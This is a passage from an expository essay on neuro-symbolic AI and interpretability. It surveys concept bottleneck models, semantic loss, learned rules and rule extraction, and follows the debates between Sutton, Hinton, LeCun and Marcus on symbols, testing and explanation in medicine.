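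The bottleneck lets a user change a concept's value and see the effect. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image can overwrite the model's value for it, and f recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, without any radiologists, by replacing predicted concept values with the recorded ones in a fixed order. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. They took the result as a hint that a radiologist and a model together might do better than either alone, but said that showing this would take careful studies with people.

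Koh and colleagues ran a similar simulation on a model that identifies 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. Accuracy again improved considerably, but only after the simulated expert corrected several groups of attributes. They called these results optimistic, because the expert never made a mistake and every bird of a species had the same recorded attributes.

Correction did not always help. When Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for the x-rays, the model's concepts drifted from the radiologists' meanings, and replacing them with the true values made the grades slightly less accurate. Correction works only if f treats each number as a measure of the concept named in its label. Correction was also less effective when f was a simple weighted sum than when it was a small network, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why, since the two had been about equally accurate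 beforehand.

The x-ray model also shows that readable concepts do not guarantee a readable rule. Its f is a three-layer neural network, so a radiologist can read and experiment with the ten concept values but cannot read how f combines them. The bird model's f is a weighted sum, with one weight for each pair of attribute and species. Each weight has a meaning, so this stage is decomposable in Lipton's sense, but there are 22,400 of them.

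A user who changes a concept learns about the model, not about the patient. In an example from Koh and colleagues, a model might use swelling to predict arthritis because the two often occur together. Lowering the value for swelling would then lower the predicted grade, though reducing the swelling in the knee might do nothing for the arthritis.

Koh and colleagues also looked for the same concepts in a network that had learned to grade x-rays without being taught them. They trained simple predictors, called probes, to recover each concept from the network's internal values. The probes' typical error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models. Probes also give no clear way to change how the network uses a single concept, so it is hard to test whether that concept affected the grade. This comparison supports building concepts in from the start, at least when experts already agree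 on which ones matter.

### A program for each question

The adding system and the arthritis model go through the same stages for every input. The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) instead generates a new program for each question. It answers questions about pictures of simple objects, such as whether a purple matte object has the same shape as a red object to the left of a green cube.

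One network finds the objects in the picture, and another describes each of them as a list of numbers. A third network translates the question into a program built from a small set of operations, such as "filter" and "relate". For a scene with four objects, the program for this question runs roughly as follows:

1. Filter the objects for green cubes. The result is four numbers, each the probability that the corresponding object is a green cube.
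2. Find the objects to the left of that cube.
3. Keep the red ones.
4. Separately, filter the whole scene for purple matte objects.
5. Compare the shapes of the two objects found. The answer is "no", with a probability of 0.98.

To decide whether an object is a cube, the system converts the object's description into a point in a "shape space" and compares it with a point that stands for "cube". The more closely the two match, the higher the probability that the object is a cube. Training sets the position of the "cube" point, so nobody has to define a cube. Mao and colleagues call the procedure "quasi-symbolic" because its steps pass probabilities to one another instead of yes-or-no values.

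The system learned from pictures, questions and answers, without example programs or labels for colour and shape. Its object finder, however, had already been trained on 4,000 images with the objects marked. Training began with easy questions about single objects, then moved on to relations and then to longer questions. The translator received a reward whenever its program led to the right answer. The system answered 98.9% of the test questions correctly after training on fewer than a tenth of the training images in CLEVR, a standard collection of computer-generated scenes. Two leading neural systems scored 54% and 67% with a tenth of the images, though both reached about 99% with all of them.

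CLEVR's scenes are computer-generated, so the true properties of every object are known, and Mao and colleagues could check the system's symbols as well as its answers. The system classified colours, shapes, sizes and materials correctly about 99% of the time, and more than 99.9% of its programs matched the questions. This is good evidence that a network can learn symbols with their intended meanings from answers alone, at least in a world as small as CLEVR's. The system learned concepts only as well as the training questions required, so it was less accurate on spatial relations such as "left of", which CLEVR never asks about directly.

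A reader inspecting this trace has to check that the symbols fit the picture, as with the digit sum, and also that the program fits the question. Both checks are easy for a question about cubes. If the program is wrong, the reader can find the error but not its cause, which lies inside the network that translated the question.

### Rules that disappear after training

Some hybrids use rules only while the network is learning. A well-known method of this kind is semantic loss, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) proposed in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*. It penalizes a network according to how likely its outputs are to break a rule:

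semantic loss = −log P(the outputs satisfy the rule).

The method calculates this probability by adding up combinations, as in the table for the car. Suppose the network in the car that must stop outputs 0.9 for "red light", 0.2 for "pedestrian" and, directly, 0.6 for "stop". The probability that a red light or a pedestrian is present is 0.92. The rule holds if either is present and the car stops, or if neither is present and the car keeps going, so its probability is 0.92 × 0.6 + 0.08 × 0.4 = 0.584, and the loss is 0.54. If the network raised "stop" to 0.95, the loss would fall to 0.13. Training multiplies this loss by a chosen weight and adds it to the usual error.

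Xu and colleagues gave a network 100 labelled images of digits and many more without labels. The penalty for breaking the rule that every image shows exactly one digit let the network learn from the unlabelled images too, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 98%.

But the rule is used only during training, so the finished car would calculate "stop" from the pixels alone. The network is also not guaranteed to obey the rule. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues asked a simple network for the shortest path between two points on a small grid. The penalty raised the share of answers that were connected paths between the right points from 7% to 70%, so 30% still broke the rule. Marra and colleagues distinguish between encouraging a system to comply and enforcing compliance, which requires an explicit layer that checks, repairs or rejects outputs while the system is in use. They think explicit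 rules also make the system easier to inspect, since a person can see how the predicted symbols led to the output.

The usual categories can hide this difference. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro, 2025), a survey of the field, separates methods that use rules to constrain outputs from "post-inference forensic strategies", which reconstruct a plausible line of reasoning afterwards. The first group includes methods that apply rules only as a training penalty, so a system in that group can still have no trace. Someone who wants to inspect a system's decisions needs to ask whether it uses the rules to compute each output.

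The two approaches also differ in what their rules can express. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) points out that semantic loss uses propositional logic, which has no variables, while DeepProbLog's rules can range over any number of objects. A semantic loss penalty about pedestrians would therefore need a separate symbol for each pedestrian on the street.

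### Learning the rules as well as the symbols

In all the designs with explicit rules so far, a person knew the rule or at least the operations available, but often nobody does. *Logic of Hypotheses* (Bizzaro and Daniele, 2025) lets people write the parts of a rule they know and leaves the rest to be chosen during training. It adds a "choice operator" to ordinary logic, written as a list in square brackets. For example, the formula "[a, b] and [c, d] and not e" stands for four possible rules, because either a or b fills the first gap and either c or d fills the second.

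During training, every option in a list has a weight between 0 and 1, and the method ensures that exactly one weight in each list is above 0.5. Training shifts the weights until the chosen options fit the data. At any point, a person can read off the current rule by taking the highest-weighted option from each list.

The rule a person reads may not be the one the system follows. During training, the system works with degrees of truth such as 0.6, and many methods compute "and" by multiplying them. Two statements that are each true to degree 0.6 both round to "true", but their product, 0.36, rounds to "false", so the written rule and the trained system would disagree. Bizzaro and Daniele avoid this by using Gödel logic, in which "and" takes the smaller of two values and "or" takes the larger. In this logic, rounding the inputs before applying the rule always gives the same result as rounding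 the output afterward. The extracted rule therefore produces the same yes-or-no decisions as the trained system when both receive the same symbols.

Their wildfire example shows how a system can combine known and unknown parts. The system receives a computer-generated aerial image and seven facts about conditions such as wind and recent rain, and must predict whether there is a risk of fire. The correct rule requires fuel, dryness and a trigger. There is fuel if the image shows a forest, or if it shows dry vegetation and there is wind. In one test, Bizzaro and Daniele gave the system the three correct component rules mixed with 12 plausible but wrong ones. The system had to select among them while learning to recognize forests and dry vegetation. It did better when they supplied more of the correct rule in advance.

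A harder test used noughts and crosses. Each square was an image of a handwritten digit, with 0 for a cross, 1 for a nought and 2 for an empty square, and the only label was whether crosses had won. The system had to discover both the three symbols and the rule for winning. One version found the exact rule, the eight lines of three, in 4 of 30 training runs. The rules extracted from that version scored 0.99 on average, where 1 is perfect.

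On the same task, a rival method, Differentiable Logic Networks, scored 0.96 as a trained network, but the rules the researchers extracted from it scored only 0.37. Those rules would have been a readable description of a computation the network did not perform. An extracted rule is useful to an inspector only with some assurance, such as the result about rounding, that the network follows it.

Bizzaro and Daniele named the symbols in this experiment after training. They looked at which images activated each of the network's three outputs and labelled the outputs "cross", "nought" and "blank" accordingly. This is easy with only three kinds of square. It would be much harder if the outputs matched no familiar category, and the extracted rule would then precisely relate symbols that nobody could name.

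### Taking the symbols from a pretrained model

Large pretrained models can avoid the need to train a special network for each set of symbols. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, asked such models to list the relevant symbols in an image or text, then ran an ordinary program written by a person on the list. Systems in which a language model writes the program or calls a solver raise further questions about what the answer explains.

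One of their examples shows how the list helps with debugging. A CLEVR question asked what material a green cylinder was made of, and the system answered "rubber" when the right answer was "metal". The list of symbols showed that the model had recorded the cylinder as rubber, so the program had worked correctly and the mistake was in the perception. If the model had answered directly, the researchers would have had only the word "rubber", or an explanation that might not describe how the model reached that answer.

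Stein and colleagues compared this approach with hybrids trained for five particular tasks. The pretrained models did better by 39 percentage points at working out family relationships from a text and by 15 at CLEVR. The trained hybrids did better by 11 points at adding five handwritten digits, by 25 at evaluating handwritten arithmetic, and by 31 at identifying plants from their leaves. The pretrained models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are far behind the models of late 2026. Larger models also did better than smaller ones, so the results probably understate what the approach can do now.

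For interpretability, the main advantage of a pretrained model is that it has learned words from a vast range of human text and images. It is more likely to use "metal" as people do than a small network that has seen only one collection of pictures and learned from the final answers. Stein and colleagues found signs of this in cases that a trained hybrid got right and a prompted model got wrong. The trained hybrid had often reached the right answer from the wrong symbols. But a large pretrained model is a more opaque source of symbols, with billions of adjustable numbers compared with about 44,000 in DeepProbLog's digit reader.

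### What a trace shows and what it omits

It matters when people can read a trace, as well as what it contains. In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) argues that AI agents, which take actions as well as giving answers, need points at which a person can check and change the computation before it produces an output. For example, a company could check the amount of a refund before an agent pays it. Yang requires each checkpoint to have a meaning that people understand and to affect everything computed after it. A rule used only as a training penalty fails the second requirement. A concept bottleneck meets both but offers only one checkpoint, which Yang thinks is too few to locate the cause of a mistake in a long computation. A system that builds a proof has a checkpoint after every step.

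Yang accepts that the values at these checkpoints come from an opaque computation. The proposal also faces practical obstacles. Most existing hybrids have a small neural part and work in one narrow field, and nobody has a set of symbols broad enough for everything a language model can discuss.

Marra and colleagues say in a November 2026 paper that a trace is faithful only to the symbolic computation, not to the network's part. In the digit example, the trace contains the candidate digits, their probabilities, the addition rule, and the two derivations of 7 with their weights. The system used all of these to compute the 0.74, so the trace describes that part of the computation correctly. It does not show which pen strokes led the network to give 3 a higher probability than 5. It also cannot establish that the image shows a 3, or that about 80% of the images the network scores at 0.8 for a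 3 are 3s. Marra and colleagues suggest adding other methods to explain the network's part, such as tracing its internal circuits.

Both of their conditions for calling a hybrid interpretable by design are hard to meet. The first, a limit on the complexity of the symbolic reasoning, can be exceeded even in addition. Two digits can produce a given sum in at most ten ways, but five digits can produce a sum of 22 in 6,000 ways. A reader may need only the one or two most probable derivations if the network's predictions are confident, because most of the others then have negligible probability. When the predictions are uncertain, the probability spreads over many derivations, so the trace is longest just when a person has most reason to read it. Learned rules can also be long. On census data, the formulas that Bizzaro and Daniele extracted averaged 17 alternatives, each with three or four conditions.

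The second condition, that the neural and symbolic parts give the symbols the same meaning, applies to the numbers as well as the names. Marra and colleagues give the example of a network that receives 0.7 and 0.2 as the probabilities of two independent events. The probability that both occur is 0.14, but an ordinary network can learn to combine the two numbers differently, and its output can be wrong even if it is kept between 0 and 1. DeepProbLog's symbolic part always combines probabilities correctly, but the small network at the end of Koh and colleagues' arthritis model is not constrained to do so.

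A trace does not show whether the network identified its inputs correctly. If the network took the 3 for a 5 and the 4 for a 2, the trace would read "5 + 2 = 7", with a correct sum and a valid derivation. Anyone looking at the two images would notice the mistake immediately, but it would be much harder to notice with symbols that people find difficult to judge. When Stein and colleagues asked people to check a trained hybrid's descriptions of leaves, the participants agreed so little about texture that their answers could not establish whether the system was right.

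## The case for letting learning supply the structure

In every hybrid described so far, people chose some of the structure in advance: the clinical concepts for the knee x-rays, the operations for questions about cubes, and the candidate rules for wildfires. Several of the most influential researchers in machine learning think this is a mistake and want systems to learn such structure from data. They argue that AI does not need built-in symbols to become as able as people. They also argue that people can rely on a system they cannot read if they have tested it well, though evidence about capability does not settle this question of trust.

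### The bitter lesson

The claim about capability rests largely on history. Its best-known statement is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta. Sutton argues that researchers tend to plan projects as though computing power will stay the same. If it did, the best way to improve a program would be to give it what people already know about the problem. This does improve the program at once, but as computation gets cheaper, simpler methods that can use more of it eventually overtake the program built on human knowledge. Sutton thinks two kinds of method can keep improving with more computation: search, which tries out possibilities, and learning.

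Chess is his first example. The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, where programs also learned by playing against themselves. In the 1970s the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Entrants that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. *Hinton Turing Lecture 2018 Deep Learning* makes a similar point about programs that produce a string of words. People tried for a long time to write such a program by hand and could not, but neural network researchers eventually got one to work using only learning.

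Sutton's other point directly contradicts Marcus. He regards the contents of minds as endlessly complex and wants researchers to stop looking for simple ways to represent space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries. While Marcus wants a system to start with basic frameworks for space, time and causality, Sutton would build in only methods that let the system discover such things for itself.

In the example of the car that must stop, a rule with two symbols quickly produces sensible behaviour. But it will not stop the car for a cyclist or a police officer's raised hand until somebody adds a symbol for each, and nobody can list everything a car will meet on the street. A network trained on enough driving could learn to respond to a raised hand even if no engineer had thought of it. The written rule still has the advantage that anyone who reads it can see its gaps, which is not true of the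 gaps in a network's training.

In Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, reprinted from Nature in November 2025, Sutton says that the lesson still applies and that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". Earlier that year, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members whether neural networks alone would be enough to match human intelligence, and the vast majority said no, which puts Sutton in the minority. But his essay is about how often expert opinion of this kind has been wrong.

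Sutton's history is better evidence against writing human strategy into programs than against symbols. A chess program searches through explicit moves under exact rules, and Scientific American notes that Stockfish, the best chess program, pairs a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves. Marcus counts AlphaGo as a hybrid, while Sutton counts progress in Go as a victory for search and learning, and both descriptions are accurate. The approaches that lost in these games relied on human strategic knowledge. Sutton also acknowledges that modern vision networks keep a few built-in ideas, such as convolution. His argument therefore applies to some hybrids much more than others. It applies strongly to Cyc, which has more than 25 million axioms about everyday life, but hardly at all to DeepProbLog's addition rule, since no amount of data will improve on that rule.

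Sutton also discusses only performance, not whether people can understand the winning programs. His history therefore does not address readability as a reason for building in human concepts. If he is right, a designer who uses them for that reason should expect to lose some performance, and to lose more as computers improve.

### Symbols in behaviour rather than in the machine

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, doubts that even people think in symbols. In One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop*, he says that people understand a sentence by associating each word with a "big feature vector", in effect a long list of numbers, rather than by translating the sentence into another string of symbols. In his account, their knowledge lies in how these features interact. On this view, a builder who insists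 on explicit symbols is copying a feature that human thought doesn't have.

Marcus writes in *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI* (2022) that Hinton, in a 2015 talk, likened symbols to one of the greatest blunders in the history of science. Around 2018, Hinton compared work on symbols to wasting time on petrol engines when electric engines were obviously the way forward. In MIT Technology Review's *A debate between AI experts shows a battle over the technology's future* (2020), Danny Lange, who ran AI research at the software company Unity, likened trying to mimic the human brain with symbols to building a mechanical horse in the 18th century instead of inventing the combustion engine. Marcus replied that he had heard the opposite from Bengio, who had told him that deep learning's only commitment was to be neurologically based.

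Both comparisons assume that networks can do everything that symbols were supposed to do. Jacob Browning, a philosopher then at New York University, and LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, give reasons to think so in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* (2022). They accept that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols by strict rules. In arithmetic, for example, (3 − 2) − 1 is 0 but 3 − (2 − 1) is 2, so a system has to take the steps in the right order. They ask whether people must build this ability in or whether a network can learn it.

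Browning and LeCun's argument draws on a dispute about human minds. Marcus belongs to a tradition that treats much of cognition, including a capacity for symbols, as inborn. Browning and LeCun describe an alternative in which people think mostly by imagining what might happen and predicting the best outcome. On this account, people invented symbols late, to coordinate with others, and still learn them from outside, through words, maps and written arithmetic. If so, a network might also learn them from many examples of people using them. In their view, the network has to produce the right behaviour, however it works inside.

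They conclude that a built-in symbolic module would do harm by forcing all reasoning through an "unnecessary and unmotivated bottleneck", and that it could prevent networks from finding solutions that programmers would never think of. They add that hybrids have existed since the 1980s without proving to be a complete solution, and that critics of neural networks have repeatedly mistaken temporary obstacles for permanent limits. They still do not want research on hybrids to stop, and say that people should use what works.

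Browning and LeCun object to a bottleneck that Koh and colleagues built on purpose. Their arthritis model cannot use a pattern in the x-ray that has no name, however useful it is. Browning and LeCun give a good reason to expect this restriction to limit what a system can do, but they do not consider that somebody might want it anyway, to see what the system is doing.

Marcus rejected Browning and LeCun's appeal to history. He wrote that past success does not guarantee future success, and gave the example of technology start-ups, whose value kept rising and then stopped. He also pointed out that LeCun himself builds a good deal of structure into his systems. Convolution, the basis of LeCun's most famous work, is an innate constraint on how a network learns, and LeCun's plan for future AI has six built-in modules, one of which contains a part that training cannot change. Marcus asked why anyone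 who accepts all this should object to building in symbols. He repeated the evidence from infants, which he said Browning and LeCun had ignored, and added that bees can apply what they know about the sun's path to lighting conditions they have never seen.

In 2022 the image generator DALL-E sometimes drew a pink beagle when asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, and Marcus noted that Google's mathematical model Minerva struggled to multiply four-digit numbers. Current models do both tasks easily. This favours Browning and LeCun, who expected networks to overcome such failures. However, many current systems also run code or call a calculator, and researchers disagree about which side that supports.

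A more technical part of their argument was already doubtful. Browning and LeCun define a hybrid as a model with a symbolic part that is not differentiable, meaning that calculus cannot trace an error back through it to adjust the weights. They say such a part is incompatible with deep learning, and Scientific American reports that LeCun has called neuro-symbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning. But DeepProbLog had passed errors back through its addition rule four years earlier. Some hybrids also don't depend on handwritten rules. In Communications of the ACM's *Neurosymbolic AI*, Asim Munawar of IBM describes "logical neural networks" that can learn rules nobody gave them, as Bizzaro and Daniele's system can. The objection does hold for a fixed symbolic program attached to a network, but Marcus says people in the field are not trying to build that.

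Bengio's position is close to LeCun's. According to Marcus, Bengio explicitly denied in their public debate of December 2019 that AI needs symbol manipulation. But he wanted deep learning itself to achieve what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 2, which is slow, deliberate thinking, as opposed to the rapid judgements of System 1. Marcus thinks this project "looks suspiciously like" an attempt to implement the reasoning and abstraction for which others wanted symbols. If Bengio succeeded, a network would reason step by step, but its steps would be operations on long lists of numbers, no easier for a person to interpret than the rest of the network.

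### Whether LeCun came round

Marcus also accused LeCun of accepting symbol manipulation after dismissing it for years. In 2015 LeCun, Bengio and Hinton ended an article in Nature by calling for new methods to replace the "rule-based manipulation of symbolic expressions" with operations on large vectors. In 2018 LeCun called Marcus's defence of hybrids "mostly wrong". Yet in 2022 he and Browning wrote that everyone working in deep learning agrees that symbolic manipulation is necessary for human-like AI. Marcus called this a "monumental concession, if not a complete about-face". He quoted the Stanford computer scientist Christopher Manning, who sensed "some evolution" in LeCun's position and asked whether everyone in the field agreed even then.

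The charge is partly fair, because "everyone agrees" poorly describes a field whose leaders had spent years attacking symbols. But Browning and LeCun accepted only that AI must be able to do what people do with symbols. They still rejected a built-in mechanism for doing it. LeCun answered "Absolutely not!" in Communications of the ACM when asked whether networks need a specific mechanism for symbol manipulation. He did want architectures that could reason, and he did not object to others calling them neurosymbolic. That position is compatible with the 2015 article, which also proposed replacing symbols with vectors. Marcus overstated it when he wrote that LeCun had acknowledged "the inevitability of hybrid AI".

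He could write this because he defines hybrids broadly. He argues that how a system acquires an ability is separate from how it works afterwards, so a network that learns to manipulate symbols is still a hybrid. He also denies ever having said that symbols must be innate. In *The Algebraic Mind* he called it unlikely, but not impossible, that they are learned. This brings the two sides much closer on capability, but it does little to make the system easier to inspect, since people might be unable to find or read the symbols that a network had learned. Lange told MIT Technology Review that networks learn abstractions "that we as humans cannot interpret" and that this makes them efficient at so many tasks.

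### Testing in place of explanation

These critics say much less about opacity than about symbols. Browning and LeCun ask whether hybrids will help with the ethical problems of AI and answer only "no". Communications of the ACM reports that LeCun regards explainability as a "non-issue". Hinton has dismissed the need for explainable AI, according to Data Science Central's *Why I agree with Geoff Hinton*.

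Their main premise is that people cannot explain most of their own judgements either. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton gives the example of someone halfway through writing a sentence when a word comes to mind because it fits. The writer has "no idea" why it came to mind or how they decided that it fitted. They can make up an explanation afterwards, which is probably partly true but is incomplete. In the terms that Jacovi and Goldberg use for machines, the explanation is plausible but not faithful.

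People also depend on tools they do not understand. A researcher interviewed for Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* points out that doctors use magnetic resonance imaging without really knowing how it works. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, a reply to Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy, LeCun argued that working inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. But he was defending research methods. A society can reasonably use a method before it has a theory to explain it and still want to know why a particular person was refused treatment.

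The philosopher Alex John London has made the most careful version of this argument, which concerns medicine. Theunissen and Browning (2022) quote his central passage in *Putting explainable AI in context*. London writes that doctors often have only fragmentary knowledge of causes and are usually uncertain, so using an opaque but accurate system is not radically different from much of what they already do. He argues that patients most need careful testing of whether a treatment or tool works in practice. When people put explanation ahead of testing, "patients suffer, resources are wasted, and progress is delayed".

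Advocates of learned structure argue that people trust human experts who have been right before, even when those experts cannot say accurately how they reach their judgements, so it would be inconsistent to demand more of a machine. In their view, regulators and users should ask for tests, which measure directly how often a system is right, because an explanation may be convincing and false.

Marcus agrees with much of this and also regards validation as the key to trust, but he disagrees with LeCun about whether networks alone will pass the tests. In his reply to Browning and LeCun, Marcus hopes that a better account of how systems acquire symbols will lead to AI that is "safe, trustworthy and interpretable", but he does not explain how learned symbols would become interpretable.

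The comparison with human experts is weaker than it looks. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* accepts that the brain is a black box and that people rationalize their decisions afterwards, but points out that we can question a person about a decision. A patient can ask a surgeon whether her diabetes affected the decision, and the answer may reveal something the surgeon overlooked, even if it poorly describes what happened in the surgeon's brain. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, share Hinton's premise but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that since people find experts' imperfect explanations worth having, imperfect explanations of machines may be worth having too. They cite a study in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they also saw heat maps.

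### How far a track record goes

A track record is good evidence of how a system will perform on new cases that resemble the old ones. Google trained a system to detect diabetic eye disease on sharp, well-lit, perfectly centred photographs, and its diagnoses were correct about 90% of the time, roughly as often as a person's. In real clinics, many photographs were dim, blurred or off-centre. According to Theunissen and Browning, the system did far worse on these or could not read them at all, and it became a burden to the nurses who had to use it. Explaining each diagnosis would not have helped much. The developers needed to test the system in the clinics where people would use it, because a good laboratory score did not show how it would perform there.

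A second medical case is harder for the critics. A neural network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real because hospitals had treated these patients more intensively. But a hospital that relied on the network to decide whom to send home would have denied them the care that kept them alive. Testing the network on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed its prediction. In Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable*, the computer scientist Dmitry Malioutov says that without a readable model to expose such a mistake "you could accidentally kill people". A clinical trial might also have exposed the mistake, but it would have put patients at risk.

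Rare failures are also difficult to rule out by testing. If a system fails independently in each case with probability p, its chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs this chance to be below 5%, which takes about 3/p tests in a row without a failure. Marcus and Davis imagined a pedestrian detector that could be wrong only once in a million cases. Testing it at this confidence level would take about three million flawless tests, or 30 million with the safety margin they recommended. The tests must also resemble the streets where the car will drive, and an engineer who retrains the network has to start the tests again.

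Reading a rule can replace some of this testing. A person can check the car's rule in a minute without a test drive, though the network that supplies the symbols still needs its millions of tests. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) argues that complex AI systems are harder to test than other critical software because their decisions depend on context and often on thousands or millions of factors.

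Users may reasonably ask only for a good track record when conditions are stable and mistakes soon come to light. *Building a house without foundations?*, an interview study of AI in intensive care across 24 countries, includes several doctors who think this way. One would be comfortable with an unexplained system given evidence that it works. Another compares it to anaesthesia monitors, whose patented algorithms give doctors a number without an explanation. A third points to what a track record leaves open, saying that everyone will be happy with a black box until it stops working or people use it for something it was not meant for.

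### When someone needs a reason

High stakes alone do not create a need for explanation. An MRI scan can determine whether a patient has surgery, yet hardly anyone asks to see the scanner's calculations. The need is clearest when a decision concerns one person who may want to challenge it. A rejected loan applicant who knows that the bank's system is right about 95% of applicants still cannot tell whether she is among the other 5%. If she learns that the system recorded only half her income, she can correct the mistake. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) gives people's need to contest high-stakes decisions as one reason for explanations.

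Hatherley and colleagues take from the philosopher Maya Krishnan three problems that opacity is supposed to cause for doctors, and testing addresses the first two better than the third. Doctors may lack justification for accepting a recommendation, but a system's good record can provide it. They may be unable to detect discrimination, but testers can compare error rates between groups of patients without opening the system, if they know which groups to compare. The third problem is disagreement between doctor and system. If a doctor thinks a patient has cancer and a system with a better record indicates otherwise, the records are a reason to trust the system. But before she defers to it, she needs to know whether it took account of the symptom that worries her, and the records do not show this.

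Some decisions also depend on values. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* warns that opaque systems could bring back paternalistic medicine, in which patients accept decisions without hearing the reasons for them. The problem is sharpest when doctors propose to stop treatment. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, disputes between families and hospitals often arise because nobody has made clear whether the reason for stopping is that treatment cannot work or that resources are short. An accurate forecast of survival does not settle which reason applies. The same article allows that better accuracy might still outweigh the loss of transparency, since a clear explanation of a wrong prognosis does not serve the patient well.

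Even if someone is owed a reason for a decision, a machine may not be able to give it. In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) compared the explanations AI systems give users with the purposes that giving reasons serves in law. They found that these explanations fail several of those purposes, and concluded that a legal right to them could sometimes do users more harm than good. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) is more hopeful. It argues that the law can, and sometimes should, demand explanations from AI systems, but that other ways of holding them accountable are more suitable in other situations.

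Theunissen and LeCun's co-author Browning propose one such alternative, "institutional explanations", because they argue that neither accuracy scores nor post-hoc explanations give medical staff enough reason to rely on a system. Institutional explanations cover who built the system, what data they used, how they consulted the people who would use it, and how they will find and correct its failures. A doctor who knows that developers trained a skin-cancer detector mainly on light-skinned patients knows when to be wary of it, even without access to its weights. This information helps a hospital decide whether to use the detector and for which patients, but it cannot explain why the detector classified a particular patient's mole as harmless. A hybrid's trace could explain that only if the patient or her doctor could check its symbols against the mole.

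## The argument that rules do not remove opacity

LeCun and Hinton argue that people can do without explanations if a system has passed enough tests. Other critics want to see inside AI systems but doubt that rules and symbols will make this possible. Many of these critics work on AI safety, and they have argued the point for years on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites. Even if their objections refute the claim that hybrids remove opacity, hybrids could still make some decisions easier to inspect than a network alone would.

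### When the network makes the judgement

Marcus counts AlphaGo as a hybrid. Any Go player can read its search as a series of moves and replies, but its choice of move depends more on its network's scores for the resulting positions. The network learned to score positions from a huge number of earlier games, and nobody can say how any of them contributed to a particular score. A printout of the whole search would therefore leave out the main reason for the move.

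Demanding a fuller explanation could produce a misleading one. A programmer could have AlphaGo pick out a few continuations in which the network's favoured move turns out well. A player might find them convincing, although the program chose them only because they agreed with the move's score. If the player refuted one, the score would stay the same, so the explanation would be plausible but not faithful to how AlphaGo chose the move. The programmer could also make more of the decision rest on readable steps by giving the search more computing time and the network less, but AlphaGo would then play worse.

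The car that must stop divides the work in the same way, with a network doing the hard part and a rule making the final decision. But a passenger can check the network's output by looking at the light. A score of 0.63 for a Go position is a forecast of how the game will end, and even a strong player cannot confirm it by looking at the board. Medical systems could produce either kind of output. If a network reports a bone spur, a radiologist knows what to look for. If it reports a high risk of death and a rule then refers high-risk patients to a specialist, the trace is clear but gives almost no explanation for the referral.

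This objection succeeds when the network's output is itself the judgement that people want explained, because adding rules after that point does not help explain it. The objection is much weaker when the network only identifies things that people can see for themselves, since they can check its output without understanding how the network produced it.

### Labels and what they stand for

Even a system with no neural network can be less clear than it looks. Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, starts from a small causal diagram of the kind the computer scientist Judea Pearl popularized. The season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of them can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The calculations do not use the labels that make this diagram seem clear. The same code could describe how the season affects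 room temperature and exercise, how those affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. If someone replaced every label with a random string, the model would make the same calculations, but no reader could tell what it was about.

The car's rule would become "if K7 or Q2, then B4", and the probability of B4 would still be 0.92.

For Wentworth, interpretability means connecting the parts of a model to things in the world, and a label does not make that connection. A researcher who finds a neuron that seems to detect trees has to test whether it does. A node labelled "tree" needs the same test, and Wentworth thinks people are no better at testing labelled nodes than neurons. He even sees an advantage in unlabelled neurons, since nobody is tempted to assume they already know what one means.

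Rule extraction, which turns a trained network into a list of rules, shows how much the labels contribute. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, review several methods, including one called NeSyFOLD for networks that classify images. It works in four steps:

1. It runs the training images through the network and records how strongly each filter, or pattern detector, in the last convolutional layer responds.
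2. It turns each response into a 1 or a 0, using a threshold calculated for that filter.
3. A rule-learning program looks for rules that predict the type of scene from these ones and zeros.
4. For each filter in the rules, it finds the images that activate the filter most, compares the active regions with object outlines that people have drawn, and takes the name of the object that overlaps most.

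Before the fourth step, one rule classifies an image as a kitchen if filter 54 is active and filter 3 is not. The logic is explicit, but a reader cannot learn from it which features of the image indicate a kitchen. After the fourth step, the method can produce rules such as "bedroom if there is a bed and a pillow and no sink". The whole improvement comes from the labels, as Wentworth's argument implies. But each label is only the best match among the objects that people outlined, so a filter labelled "pillow" might also respond to folded towels.

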